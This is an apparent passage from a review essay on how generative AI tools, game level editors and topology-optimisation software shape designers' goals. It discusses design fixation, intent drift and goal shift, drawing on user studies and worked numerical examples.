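If a generator's outputs are repetitive, people who work from them may repeat themselves too. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "fixation" to the models themselves, meaning that a model's architecture, imbalances in its training data and the way people write prompts confine its designs to a narrow range. The word is partly a metaphor, because a model doesn't become attached to an early idea as a person can.

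In one study, ten novice designers used ChatGPT and Midjourney to create 96 office chair designs. Only two of the pictures showed a chair from the front, and most of the rest showed it at a 45-degree angle. Many designs put a new surface on an ordinary chair, such as a puzzle pattern on a standard ergonomic seat.

ChatGPT's text showed similar tendencies. One designer asked for a "cloud"-themed chair, meaning something soft and cosy, but ChatGPT kept describing sleek furniture for technology offices, apparently because "cloud" also refers to cloud computing. This is intent drift, since the designer still wanted a soft chair. Another designer asked for something made of bamboo and got an "ergonomic structure".

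Nearly all the participants pasted ChatGPT's text into Midjourney unchanged, and only two edited the prompts it wrote. Any repetition in the text could therefore carry over into the images. Seven of the ten participants noticed repetition in ChatGPT's ideas, and eight noticed it in Midjourney's images. One experienced participant found ChatGPT's suggestions too futuristic, with too many LED lights, and rejected them all.

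### Rougher images and other remedies

Older research found that people fixate less on rough or partial pictures than on polished ones, and Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggested that image generators should produce rougher output. Lin, Kittur and colleagues (2025) built *Inkspire*, a tool that does this. Designers at a large car company had told them that generated images looked "too complete" to build on, so they could only accept or discard them. Inkspire turns each generated image into a faint line drawing and places it under the designer's canvas. The designer draws over it, and each new stroke produces a new image. The tool also suggests concrete analogies for abstract themes, such as a tortoise or an armadillo for a "protective" car.

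Twelve people, half of them professional designers, designed one object with Inkspire and another with a more ordinary tool that turns sketches and prompts into pictures. They rated Inkspire higher for exploration (5.8 versus 3.8 on a seven-point scale) and inspiration (5.9 versus 4.0). Their prompts also varied more with Inkspire. One participant started from "serenity lamp" with the ordinary tool and kept adding details about glass and the base, but tried silk, a river and a waterfall as models for a chair with Inkspire.

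This is encouraging, but Lin and colleagues didn't score fixation, and they changed several things at once. The rough drawings, the analogies or the new image after every stroke may have helped. The prompts varied partly because Inkspire supplied the words. An analogy can also steer the designer's goal. A designer who accepts "tortoise" as an analogy for a protective car has begun to treat protection as having a hard shell, though a car could equally protect people by braking early.

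As another remedy, *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) recommends telling a model to answer as a particular person, such as a software engineer who collects stamps, although some personas work better than others. It also describes showing designers AI-made variants of a successful design instead of the original. The variants keep the composition and motifs but change the visual treatment, so designers can learn why the design works without copying its look.

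Several tools let designers adjust an image along dimensions the software has identified. *FocusGen* (2026) argues that such tools help people explore alternatives they know they are missing, but not perspectives they never thought to look for. It instead proposes a simulated focus group of AI personas.

### Creative advertisements that were no more useful

In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people, mostly design students and recent graduates, to make social media advertisements for a university research group's new website. Each person worked for 25 minutes with ChatGPT and its image generator, and for 25 minutes without AI but with any other software they liked, in random order. They produced 105 usable advertisements. Five members of the research group, acting as clients, rated all of them, and 155 online volunteers rated ten each. None of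 the raters knew which advertisements were made with AI.

Clients and volunteers both rated the AI-supported advertisements as more unconventional and clearly more creative. The researchers measured unconventionality by asking whether a design was "weird", so a high score was not always praise. The volunteers also found the AI-supported advertisements more attractive, but the clients' ratings of visual appeal did not differ significantly.

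AI did not make the advertisements seem more useful to clients or volunteers. Clients predicted how well each advertisement would perform, and volunteers said whether they would click on it. The estimated effect of AI was almost exactly zero on both measures. Clients' ratings of how well the designs represented their organisation did not improve either. The estimated effect on those ratings was slightly negative, but too uncertain to count as a decline.

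The clients' comments help explain these ratings. They liked the bright colours and eye-catching compositions. They also liked the range of children and technologies in the AI-supported images. One client complained that the other advertisements used stock pictures of white human hands with robot hands. But the clients found several of the AI-supported designs too busy, with text they could not read. One client was disturbed by an image in which a figure who looked like an adult had a hand on a child.

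The research group wanted people to visit its website and take part in studies, so a striking picture was useful only if it helped with that. Designers who judged the advertisements by how striking they were would have good reason to prefer the AI-supported ones, even though those ads served the client's purpose no better. If working with AI led designers to judge that way, their goal would have moved away from the client's. Fu and colleagues did not measure designers' goals, but they asked all 36 people to pick their own best advertisement. Only 17 chose one they had made with AI, so the designers don't seem to have been overly impressed by novelty.

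AI did not make the advertisements less useful either, and people's ratings may underestimate what AI can do. Fu and colleagues cite a field study in which banner advertisements made by AI alone attracted more clicks than those made by people. They also describe an experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues in which 14 pairs of employees designed party invitations and explored a broader range of designs with an image generator than with image search.

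These results conflict with the avatar experiment less than they seem to. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted the features that sketches shared with an example, while Fu and colleagues asked people to judge whether advertisements looked creative, one at a time. A design can look original to a client who hasn't seen similar ones.

### Better separately, more alike together

Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024 that writers who could get ideas for short stories from an AI model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative but that were more similar to one another.

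A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose four designers each make a poster, and we score the brightness of its colours from 0 to 10. One common measure of how much a set of designs varies is the mean pairwise distance, which is the average difference between every possible pair. For *n* designs it is

*D* = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × (the sum of the distances between all pairs).

Without AI, the posters score 1, 2, 5 and 8. The six pairs differ by 1, 4, 7, 3, 6 and 3, so their average difference, *D*, is 4. With AI, the same designers make posters that score 7, 8, 8 and 9. The pairs then differ by 1, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 1, so *D* falls to 1. All four posters are brighter with AI, so a viewer who likes bright colours would prefer the new version of each, but someone who saw all four would find them nearly the same.

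A high mean distance can hide repetition. Posters scoring 1, 1, 9 and 9 have a mean distance of 5.3, the highest of the three sets, although there are really only two kinds of poster. Sorting designs into clusters, as Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues did, would reveal this.

With real images, researchers usually have software convert each picture into a long list of numbers, and then measure the distance between lists. Chen and colleagues did this for their 96 chairs and for 105 office chairs from the Red Dot design contest. The mean distance between the AI-made chairs was about 15% smaller for shape and 17% smaller for colour, but only 2% smaller for texture and 1% smaller overall. (The formula printed in their paper gives half the true mean, but this doesn't affect the percentages.)

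Even the larger differences are hard to interpret. Ten novices made the AI chairs in short sessions, while the contest entries came from designers working on a different task. The matching camera angles may also have made the AI chairs look more alike than they were. All the differences were statistically significant, but the test treated thousands of pairs as independent even though each chair appeared in about a hundred of them. This makes small differences look more certain than they are.

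Larger studies of text have found that AI can make people's work more alike or more varied. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write about their own cultures, some of them with AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with more than 800 people and found that seeing many AI-generated ideas increased the diversity of the group's ideas but didn't make individual ideas more creative. Those participants saw a fixed set of examples and then came up with ideas on their own, whereas a writing assistant keeps suggesting the next phrase. Whether people's work becomes more alike may depend more on how a tool delivers its suggestions than on whether AI produced them.

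The evidence from visual design is more anecdotal. Fu and colleagues noticed very bright colours and complicated compositions recurring in the AI-supported advertisements, and they suspect that a common "AI style" is forming, but they didn't measure how alike the advertisements were. If they are right, the high creativity ratings may not last, because a style stops looking unusual once it becomes common. Cultural style also needs to be measured separately, because although the clients saw a wider range of children in the AI-supported images, those children could still all be drawn in the same style.

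Not all design software makes designers' work more alike. Some optimisers widen the range of designs people explore, and a system that learns one designer's style would draw that person towards their own past work instead of everyone else's.

### From a typical design to a changed goal

Suppose a designer sets out to make a chair like a hammock but submits an ordinary office chair. She may have decided she wanted an ordinary chair, she may have run out of patience, or the image generator may have kept producing a normal backrest however she worded the prompt. Only the first is a goal shift, but the chair looks the same in all three cases.

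In *When Designers Sweat*, Cavallin and Spagnol (2026) gave 16 professional designers an hour to design a hand-held blender using whichever AI tools they preferred. They recorded the designers' screens, typing and mouse movements, and marked each "loop", in which a designer kept rewording a prompt to get the image they wanted. Three design professors then rated the results from 1 to 5.

Cavallin and Spagnol report that designers with no loops or one loop averaged at least 4.0, and those with four or more averaged 3.1. This doesn't prove that loops spoil designs. The four designers with no loops scored from 3.2 to 5.0, and a poor image generator could cause both the loops and the weak pictures. The designer with the lowest score, 2.9, used a free one and gave up on some visual details after seeing that it couldn't produce them. The recording and the interview show that the tool was the problem,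 though someone who saw only the final image might conclude that the designer had never wanted those details.

On average, the designers rated their satisfaction with their final concepts at only 2.7 out of 5. If they had adopted whatever the software produced as their new goal, they would probably have been more satisfied. So many of them seem to have kept a standard that their results didn't meet.

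In another session, a designer was asking an AI tool how people would clean the blender when, in the designer's words, "the light bulb went on". The recording shows when the idea came, but not whether it started a new goal, such as making the blender easy to clean, or was just a way to meet an old one. The study also can't show whether the designer would have had the idea without AI, because everyone in it used AI.

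Experiments could separate the explanations more directly. If the hammock designer gets a better image generator and immediately makes her hammock chair, the first generator was the obstacle. If she makes it when someone pays her to spend another hour on it, she had probably stopped early. A changed goal would show up in a before-and-after ranking of finished chairs, like the one suggested earlier for brackets. Ranking takes little effort and no skill with prompts, so if ordinary chairs moved up, neither tiredness nor a poor image generator could easily explain it.

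None of the design experiments in this section included such a test. Jansson and Smith's experiment with flawed examples comes closest, because a spill-proof cup that leaks plainly fails to meet the goal the students were given. But this method works only when the experimenters set the goal. Crilly and Cardoso point out that designers can also fixate on one interpretation of a problem, and that most experiments have looked instead at how people generate solutions. A designer who sees a hundred sleek office chairs might copy their armrests, which is the kind of effect most experiments have measured, or might come to assume that a good chair is a sleek one.

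## Game level editors in which designer and AI take turns

Cavallin and Spagnol had to review screen recordings to find when each blender designer changed course. Some game level editors make this easier by logging every move. A level is usually a grid of tiles, so the log can record that the designer placed a wall, the program added a monster beside it, and the designer deleted the monster three moves later. Researchers can replay a session from the empty grid to the finished level and see whether the designer or the program placed each tile.

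The log shows what the program proposed and what the designer did next, which a finished chair or advertisement doesn't show. It doesn't show why she deleted the monster. She may have disliked it or needed the space.

### Sentient Sketchbook

A designer using Sentient Sketchbook draws a small, coarse map for a strategy game. Each tile either lets players through or blocks them, and an open tile can hold a player's base or a resource. After every edit, the program recalculates six scores for qualities such as the balance between players and the spread of resources and shows them as bars from 0 to 100%.

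Meanwhile, a genetic algorithm generates alternatives. It makes altered copies of the designer's map, keeps the copies that do best on some measure, and alters those again. The search is short, so the results still resemble the map it started from. Up to twelve playable suggestions appear at the edge of the screen. Six come from searches that each optimize one of the six scores on display. The other six come from searches for maps that look different, regardless of quality. If the designer selects a suggestion, it replaces her map.

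*Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity* (Yannakakis, Liapis and Alexopoulos, 2014) reports on five game industry designers, all acquaintances of the researchers, who used the tool for about a week. The designers applied 22 suggestions, spread over 15 of their 24 sessions. Sixteen of these were maps that raised one of the scores, and the designers used them mostly to fine-tune a nearly finished design. They used the different-looking maps mostly near the start.

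Yannakakis and colleagues interpret the designers' preference for maps that raised the six scores as a sign that the scores suit strategy games. That may be right, but the designers also saw the scores displayed as bars throughout, which may have influenced what they preferred.

The researchers also asked the designers to look through each other's sessions on the smallest maps (8 by 8 tiles) and mark the steps that changed the direction of the design. At least two designers marked four of the six steps that applied an AI suggestion, but only 24 of the other 128 steps (19%). This is weak evidence that suggestions were more likely to change a design's direction, because four of the six were consecutive steps in a single session, and the designers could easily recognise a suggestion, which tended to change many tiles at once and break the map's symmetry.

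In one of the other two cases, the designer accepted a suggestion that changed 21 of the 64 tiles and added bases and resources that the map still lacked. The designer then added more paths between the bases and evened out the resources by hand. The suggestion seems to have been a shortcut to something the designer already wanted.

### Reframing as a benefit

Yannakakis and colleagues hoped the AI would do more than save designers time. They describe a creative act as one that reframes the task, and they think an unfamiliar map can prompt a designer to break habits. Liapis, Yannakakis and colleagues write in *Can Computers Foster Human Users' Creativity* (2016) that the result of the collaboration "surpasses both contributors' original intentions".

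One of the five designers reported new aims. Instead of making symmetrical, intricate maps, this designer had begun working from loose ideas, such as a "scattered" map or one with three players against one, and found the tool "pushing you to places you didn't really consider". This account is better evidence of a shift in goals than tile counts are, but it comes from one person, and the study had no control group. Yannakakis and colleagues argue that a control group would not necessarily have shown whether the tool fosters creativity. But it would have helped to show whether the tool, or just a week of making maps, had changed the designer's goals.

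### Qualities without a score

The designers often made symmetrical maps, and one reason they gave for ignoring suggestions was that the suggestions broke the symmetry. None of the six scores measured symmetry directly, though the program had no rule against it.

If the left half of an 8-by-8 map mirrors the right half, changing any single tile breaks the symmetry. A second random change has only a 1 in 64 chance of landing on the matching tile on the other side, and even then it has to place the right kind of tile. The algorithm doesn't reward this repair, so after a few rounds of changes hardly any symmetrical maps will be left, however much the designer cared about symmetry.

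Yannakakis and colleagues see an advantage in this. Many designers assume that a strategy map must be symmetrical to be fair, and a lopsided but balanced suggestion shows that it doesn't have to be. If a designer wanted symmetry only for fairness, she has learned a new way to make a map fair. If she wanted the map to look symmetrical, a high score for balance doesn't make up for the loss. If she stops caring about symmetry because no suggestion ever has it, something the programmers left out has changed her goal.

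Designers complained of a similar omission in the Evolutionary Dungeon Designer, an editor for rooms in dungeon adventure games. Alvarez and Font (2020), in *Learning the Designer's Preferences to Drive Evolution*, say that early versions couldn't suggest attractive rooms because the program scored only how rooms functioned. The developers later added symmetry to the qualities designers can ask the search to vary. They also let designers lock parts of a room to keep suggestions from altering them. Locking is the more general remedy because it protects everything the designer has drawn in those parts, including qualities the program doesn't score.

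Newer systems have the same difficulty. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, describes ScriptDoctor, which uses a language model to write small puzzle games. ScriptDoctor accepts a game only if a solver finds a solution of more than ten moves for every level. The survey notes that this rule can reject an interesting short puzzle.

### Morai Maker

In Sentient Sketchbook, the AI's suggestions change the map only if the designer selects one. Morai Maker, an editor for levels like those of Super Mario Bros., puts the AI's additions straight into the level. The designer builds for a while and presses "End Turn", the AI adds some pieces, and the designer carries on. *Friend, Collaborator, Student, Manager* (Guzdial, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies of Morai Maker.

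In the first study, 84 people, mostly students, each built two levels with two of three AI partners. The partners differed mainly in how much of the level they took into account, from a two-by-two patch to nearly the whole thing. The partners could add pieces but not remove them, partly to avoid undoing what the person had built. People deleted 60% of the AI's additions on average, and no partner was a clear favourite. One person praised a partner for working well with their ideas, while another was disappointed by the same partner's lack of creativity.

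All the finished levels contained structures that aren't in the original Mario game, such as floating blocks in the shape of an M. So working with AI models built to generate Mario levels did not make everyone stick to standard Mario designs. However, the partner that considered nearly the whole level tended to produce very Mario-like results with people who were already following the game's conventions. Everyone in the study had an AI partner, so we can't tell whether people would have strayed further from those conventions without one.

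For the second study, Guzdial and colleagues recruited designers who had published games, and 14 designers completed the study. They also built a new agent, a neural network that was trained on the sessions from the first study and kept learning as each designer worked. It received a reward of +0.1 for an addition the designer kept and −0.1 for one the designer deleted. Nine of the 14 felt that the agent was adapting to them, and seven felt that it was collaborating. Nine preferred the editor with the AI, two preferred it without, and three had no preference.

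Designers deleted 45% of the new agent's additions, compared with 60% in the earlier group. This is weak evidence that adaptation worked, because the two groups had different people and different software, and the new agent could not repeat an addition in a spot where the designer had already deleted it. Guzdial and colleagues also caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

The rewards also applied only to particular places. Deleting a ground tile from one gap did not make the agent less likely to put ground in the next one. After several rounds of this, one designer exclaimed, "Quit filling in the gaps!" Gaps in a Mario level are for the player to jump over, so the designer was leaving them empty on purpose, but the agent had no good way to learn that from one deleted tile at a time.

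### Designers who adapted to the agent

The 14 designers thought aloud as they worked, and many of them adapted to the agent while it adapted to them. One said, "I'll stick to its idea". Another planned to add some blocks "to satisfy its needs", and looked for changes to the level that would make the agent's stranger additions "legit". A third said the additions "make me want to do more weird things".

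Guzdial and colleagues sort designers' expectations of the AI into four roles. Some designers treated it as a friend to have fun with, some as an equal collaborator, some as a student who should follow their instructions, and some as a manager who gave them instructions or judged their work. A designer's view of the AI could change from one role to another within a session. In many of the cases where designers adapted, they were treating the AI as a manager, although everyone used the same software and it contained no instructions to defer to the AI.

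These remarks show designers changing their behaviour, but not always their goals. Some were only testing the agent to learn how to get good results from it. The designer who wanted to do weirder things comes closest to describing a new aim, but we don't know whether it lasted beyond the session. The effect probably also depends on how definite the designer's aims are at the start. One designer could imagine using the tool for inspiration, but would have found it more inhibiting than useful with "more specific goals in mind".

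Because designers adapt to the agent, its rewards are also hard to interpret. The agent receives the same +0.1 whether a designer keeps a block because they love it or because they think the agent needs it. The agent then becomes more likely to place such blocks, which the designer may take as a sign that the level needs them. Guzdial and colleagues warn that an agent like theirs could reinforce a designer's existing biases, for example by helping to produce yet another game about saving a princess. It could also reinforce a bias it introduced itself.

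### Models of the designer

A designer model is a system's learned estimate of a particular designer's style or preferences. Researchers have built two kinds for the Evolutionary Dungeon Designer.

*Designer Modeling through Design Style Clustering* (Alvarez, Font and Togelius, 2020) describes the order in which people build rooms. Its data are 8,196 intermediate versions of 180 rooms that people made with the editor. An algorithm sorted the versions into 12 clusters of similar rooms, such as nearly empty rooms or rooms with thick walls and small chambers. Four typical paths through the clusters emerged. On one, designers finish the walls before adding enemies and treasure, and on another they start by putting an obstacle in the middle.

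Alvarez and colleagues propose using these paths to guide future suggestions, so that the program could offer a next step that suits how a person works. But designers could take the same path for different reasons. For example, a session they recorded with the aim of making a very hard room followed the obstacle-in-the-middle path, which designers could equally take with other goals. Three of the four paths also end in the same cluster, labelled "balancing and optimizing", so a program that steered people along them would often lead towards the kind of room that earlier users tended to finish with.

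The other kind of model learns preferences. The editor displays its suggested rooms in a grid, arranged by two qualities such as symmetry and difficulty. When the designer applies one, the program labels it 1.0, meaning fully preferred. It labels the other rooms by their distance from it in the grid, taking off 0.2 per step until it reaches zero. A small neural network trains on these labels and then helps to score new rooms:

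score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × predicted preference.

Here quality is the program's original measure, and *w* is the network's confidence multiplied by its test accuracy, capped at 0.5, so the network's predictions count more when it seems more reliable. (Alvarez and Font's printed formula gives both terms the same weight, which appears to be a misprint.)

The test is less demanding than it sounds because all the labels come from one choice by the designer, including those on the tenth of labelled rooms that the program sets aside for testing. A network could pass by learning the pattern of labels that the program created around the chosen room, even if the designer didn't much like that room.

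### How an early choice could stick

Suppose that the program scores mazes at 0.6 for quality and open arenas at 0.7, and that it ranks all its suggestions by the formula above. At first *w* is zero and arenas come out on top. Then the designer applies a maze, because it has a corner that she wants to reuse. The network learns to predict a preference of 1.0 for mazes and 0.2 for arenas. Mazes now take the lead if

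0.6(1 − *w*) + *w* > 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.2*w*,

which holds whenever *w* is above about 0.11. At the maximum of 0.5, mazes score 0.8 and arenas 0.45. The next screen is mostly mazes, so her next choice is probably a maze too, and the program counts that as further evidence that she likes them. The cap on *w* doesn't prevent this. Even at 0.5, an arena would need a quality score more than 0.8 higher than a maze's to win.

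These numbers are invented, and the real editor is less likely to stop suggesting arenas. It keeps the best room it has found in each cell of the grid, so arenas would stay on the screen as long as the grid put them in different cells from mazes. Each choice also produces new training data, so applying an arena would shift the network back toward arenas. The designer can always ignore the suggestions and draw an arena herself.

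Designers mostly drew for themselves. In Alvarez and Font's study, 15 game design students made 105 rooms and applied suggestions only 43 times, too few for firm conclusions. The students tended to use a suggestion as a step between a first draft and a finished room, so applying one was a poor sign of what they finally wanted. Their aims also changed quickly as they got to know the tool, and the network had trouble keeping up. The study therefore documents a model that lagged behind its designers rather than trapping them, but the two problems are similar because a lagging model still promotes what the designer wanted earlier. In the second Morai Maker study, where the agent kept its training from one level to the next, one designer complained that it had learned too much from the first level and tried to apply it to the second.

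The timing of a system's learning can matter as well as what it learns from. In *Threshold Designer Adaptation*, Halina and Guzdial (2022) had 20 people create note patterns for a drumming game, each working on two songs with a different AI for each. One AI retrained whenever the person added something, while the other waited until it had enough material to fill about a fifth of a two-minute song. People kept 60% of the notes from the first AI and 73% from the second. More of them enjoyed working with the second AI, and the patterns they made with it were more varied.

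This experiment randomised the order of the two AIs, and it shows that the timing of the learning affects what designers accept. The AI also learned from patterns that designers had made, not just from which of its suggestions they kept, so it had some independent evidence of their style. But people might keep more notes because the AI had learned their preferences or because their preferences had shifted towards its suggestions, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

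### Level design since 2025

These results are out of date as measures of what AI can do. Morai Maker's agent placed individual pieces with no model of how a player moves. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes PlayCraft, a 2026 system in which one AI agent plays a browser game and another rewrites the game's code in response. Designers would probably delete far less than 60% of a current model's additions. That would make the tool more pleasant to use, but designers would have fewer occasions to stop and say what they want instead.

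The findings about people have lasted better. *Lottery and Sprint Arcade* (2026), a study of players who edit games with generative AI, found that some enjoyed the AI's unpredictability while others used it to carry out a specific vision. It connects this difference to the four roles in Morai Maker. Users of a character maker in *Democratizing Game Modding with GenAI* (2025) were similarly divided. Some wanted as much control as possible, while others expected the AI to handle everything. One user got new ideas each time they had to reword a prompt, so ideas can also come from explaining oneself to the AI.

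People felt in charge in several recent studies. In *EchoLadder* (2025), where people designed virtual reality scenes with suggestions they could accept, reject or adjust, 7 of 12 said this gave them a stronger sense of agency. A participant in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) did not feel pushed by the AI's suggestions because "I could just remove them again". These findings are evidence against the idea that designers generally feel steered, but weaker evidence that they aren't steered, since the people who wrote with opinionated assistants also felt in control because they could delete anything. Some of the video creators Jin and colleagues interviewed did worry that common AI patterns could "pull the original direction off course".

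In another kind of level editor, only the designer proposes changes. *Providing Rapid Design Feedback for 3D Obstacle Course Games* (Majercik, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that answers questions about a level, such as whether a player can finish it with only two jumps or without touching a certain platform. The tool searches more than 39 hours of simulated play in ten seconds and draws the routes it finds. One of the four outside designers who tried it had placed a ring of deadly blocks for players to jump through, but the tool found a route that skipped the ring. The designer shrank the goal and enlarged the ring until a new search found a route closer to the intended one.

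That designer's goal stayed the same while the level changed to fit it, which is how one would hope to correct intent drift. The tool can also lead a designer to accept something new. In the researchers' own demonstration, it found an unintended way around a wall, and the designer kept the route because it was hard to spot and hard to do. Majercik and colleagues also report that designers discovered directions they hadn't anticipated. So a tool can change a designer's goals without proposing levels. But here the designer chose each question and could see exactly what the answer was about.

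Other new software works directly on designers' goals. Game studios often write down three to five "pillars", short statements of what a game should be, and judge later ideas against them. *LLMs are the Ideal Candidate for Mixed-Initiative Game Design Pillar Workflows* (Geheeb, Dyrda and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model criticises a team's pillars and offers to rewrite them. In a small trial before the main studies, the researchers gave two models three pillars they had inferred from the pirate game *Sea of Thieves*. Both models turned the first and last pillars into variations on player agency, which hid what was particular about the game.

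The trial used small, inexpensive models that are now well out of date, with one rewrite per pillar, and in the tool the user decides whether to keep the original. Still, a team that accepted those rewrites would judge every later idea against blander pillars than the ones it wrote. The tool's own checks might not have revealed the problem. Gemini, one of the two models, found almost no faults in its own rewrites. When Geheeb and colleagues prompted both models to look for contradictions in the *Sea of Thieves* set, neither identified two of the pillars as too similar, because the prompt didn't mention duplicates.

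## How generative design and optimisers turn aims into numbers

An engineer has to decide exactly what each aim means before running an optimiser, whereas a game studio can write its pillars in ordinary words and debate their meaning later. The engineer has to decide first because the optimiser compares shapes only by quantities it can calculate. Some aims are easy to express as such quantities, but others can be expressed only poorly or not at all.

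### Topology optimisation

Suppose a bracket has to fit inside a box-shaped space, with bolts at one end and a load at the other. Topology optimisation works out where in that space to put material. *Generative Design by Reinforcement Learning* (Jang, Yoo and Kang, 2020) contrasts it with methods that adjust the dimensions of a given shape. Topology optimisation divides the space into small cells and gives each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid), so holes and struts can appear anywhere.

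The textbook version looks for the stiffest part that a fixed amount of material can make. Oh, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Generative Design*, write this as a search for the densities that minimise the compliance

*c* = **u**ᵀ**Ku**, subject to **Ku** = **F** and *V* / *V*₀ = *f*.

Here **F** lists the forces on the part, **u** lists how far each point moves under them, and **K** describes the part's stiffness, which depends on the densities. The condition **Ku** = **F** means that the part bends until its resistance balances the load. The other condition limits the material to a fraction *f* of the space, such as 30%.

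For a single spring, compliance (*c*) is the stiffness times the square of the displacement. A load of 100 newtons moves a spring with a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre by 2 mm, so *c* = 2 × 50 × 2 = 200. The same load moves a spring twice as stiff by 1 mm, and *c* falls to 100.

The program starts from a rough layout and calculates how it bends. For each cell, it then works out how much the compliance would fall if the cell had slightly more material. It moves material to the cells where it helps most and repeats these steps until the densities barely change. Half-dense cells would be awkward to manufacture, so the method discourages them by raising the density to a power when it calculates stiffness. If that power is 3, a half-dense cell uses half as much material as a solid one but provides only about an eighth of the stiffness. Most cells therefore end up nearly solid or nearly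 empty.

The formula's terms all concern force, movement or material, so it leaves out price, ease of repair and looks. Oh and colleagues tried to include looks when they designed car wheels. Their program also minimised the pixel-by-pixel difference between each new wheel and one already on the market, because they assumed that wheels drawn by people look better than optimised ones. This is a crude measure of appearance, since it treats a wheel and a rotated copy of it as different designs.

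Topology optimisation produces one best shape, whereas generative design is supposed to offer many. Jang and colleagues explain that one way to get more shapes is to change the problem, for instance by varying the forces, the material or the manufacturing method. Forty candidates on a screen may therefore be the best answers to forty slightly different problems. They can look very different even though the program optimised them all for the same goal.

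### A session in Autodesk Fusion

Autodesk Fusion is a CAD program with a generative design feature. The engineer first marks the areas that must be part of the result, such as the rings around the bolt holes, and the areas that must stay empty. Autodesk's *Generative design in Fusion 360 offers new ways to create and design* calls these preserve geometry and obstacle geometry. She can also supply a starting shape to steer the results. Then she enters the loads and the points where the part is fixed.

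The engineer then chooses materials and manufacturing methods. If she chooses milling, she enters the smallest tool diameter, and the program avoids shapes that tool can't cut. She also chooses an objective. In Szymeczek's 2019 class handout, *Seamless Generative Design to Manufacturing*, the choices were to minimise mass or maximise stiffness. An engineer who minimised mass also set a factor of safety, which is how many times the expected load the part should withstand.

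The choice of objective matters because the program improves an objective as far as it can but only has to satisfy a limit. If a designer minimises mass with a minimum safety factor of 2, the program keeps removing material until the part only just meets that limit, even if she thought of strength as the main aim and low weight as a bonus.

The calculation can take hours. Autodesk advertises dozens or hundreds of options from a single study. The engineer compares them, then either exports one or changes her inputs and runs the study again. NASA's *Evolved Structures Guide* warns that if she leaves out a required bolt area or empty space, she has to fix the model and rerun it.

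The guide also describes how to choose bolt positions. The engineer marks a large area where bolts could go, minimises mass, and puts bolts where thick structures form. The resulting positions suit a stiff, strong part, but a mechanic may not be able to reach them.

### Three brackets

Suppose the pump in the earlier example needs regular servicing and the mechanic has to work around the bracket. The engineer has three candidate brackets.

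| Part | Mass | Time to service the pump |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 kg | 40 minutes |
| B | 0.8 kg | 90 minutes |
| C | 0.9 kg | 45 minutes |

Minimising mass alone gives B. If she adds a limit of 60 minutes, B is excluded and C is the lightest part left. Any limit from 45 minutes to just under 90 gives the same result.

She could instead decide how many extra grams she would accept to save a minute. C saves 45 minutes over B and weighs 100 grams more, so she would prefer C to B if she would accept more than about 2.2 grams per minute. A saves only 5 more minutes than C and weighs another 100 grams, so she would choose A only if she would accept more than 20 grams per minute. Few engineers could give such a figure offhand, but choosing any of the three parts implies a range for it.

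Suppose she ends up with B. She wanted a pump that was easy to service, but she may never have entered that aim because she was thinking about loads and bolts when she set up the study. That would be intent drift, and a reminder might have prevented it.

Or she may have had no way to enter it, since the inputs described above include no field for minutes of labour. She could mark an empty space for a wrench, which would help, but the mechanic might still have to remove six other parts first. This is also intent drift, but a reminder wouldn't fix it.

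Alternatively, she may have given up the aim after seeing B, because a part weighing 0.8 kg looked so good that she decided long servicing times were acceptable. That would be a goal shift, and adding a field for servicing time would make no difference because she would now leave it blank.

If someone recorded what she wanted at the start, showing her the table would help distinguish between these explanations. If she forgot the aim or couldn't enter it, she will probably switch to C. If she gave it up, she will keep B.

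### Getting a goal into the software

Experienced CAD users can find it very hard to tell an optimiser what they want. In *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create*, Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked seven of them to use Fusion's generative design feature to design a light, strong mounting bracket for a ship's engine, a standard engineering exercise. None had used the feature before. They watched a 25-minute tutorial, worked for half an hour while a researcher observed, then continued alone for as long as they liked, thinking aloud throughout.

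Only one of the seven produced a bracket that met both the structural and the shape requirements. He was a 19-year-old student of architecture and mathematics with no industry experience. Two mechanical engineers with more than 30 years in industry met neither. Seven people are too few to show much about the effect of age or experience, but the results suggest that knowing how to design a bracket isn't enough to meet both sets of requirements.

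Specifying loads caused much of the trouble. Half of the Fusion users made mistakes converting loads into the units the program required. Many also assumed that a load applied to several bolt holes would be divided among them, when Fusion applied the full load to each. An engineer who entered 12,000 units of force to be shared across three holes would get a total of 36,000, and a much bulkier bracket. One participant wondered aloud whether Fusion would divide the load, then carried on, hoping it would. He still wanted a light bracket, so this was intent drift caused by the load he had entered.

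Designers also left some decisions to the software's defaults. One with decades of experience didn't know what to enter in the settings for milling tools and said, "I just hit okay on that". Another thought the generated bracket looked goofy and doubted that a bolt would fit, but accepted it because "this is what it gave me". He presumably still wanted the bolt to fit, but he seems to have stopped treating it as his job to make sure it did.

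The successful student also had to work around the program. He tried to keep material out of some areas by filling them with boxes, but the program squeezed material through the gaps. He met the requirements but didn't feel that the program had helped him do so. He described "making things to satisfy the software" and disliked having to trick it.

Seven participants, including one of the Fusion users, designed a bicycle bottle holder with SimuLearn, a research tool for flat plastic grids that bend into shape when heated. SimuLearn can simulate a grid the designer has drawn, suggest changes to it, or optimise it automatically. Most participants gave up on the suggestions and the optimiser after a confusing first attempt, and went back to changing the grid by hand and simulating the result. Working by hand gave them more control over each change, but almost all were neutral or unhappy about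 their final designs.

Gmeiner and colleagues then paired six new participants with people who had already learned one of the tools. When a result appeared, these guides often asked whether it was what the designer had envisioned. A support agent inside Fusion could ask the same question. The guides also sometimes suggested different goals, much as Quist did for Petra.

### Thinking in constraints

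People who use generative design describe approaching problems differently. In *Generative Design* (2023), Saadi and Yang interviewed six designers and architects about products they had made with such tools, including furniture, car components and a robot chassis. One said that in ordinary CAD they would draw a beam first and work out the connections last. With generative design, they began with the connection points and whatever was in the way: "there's a wall here, so it can't go that way".

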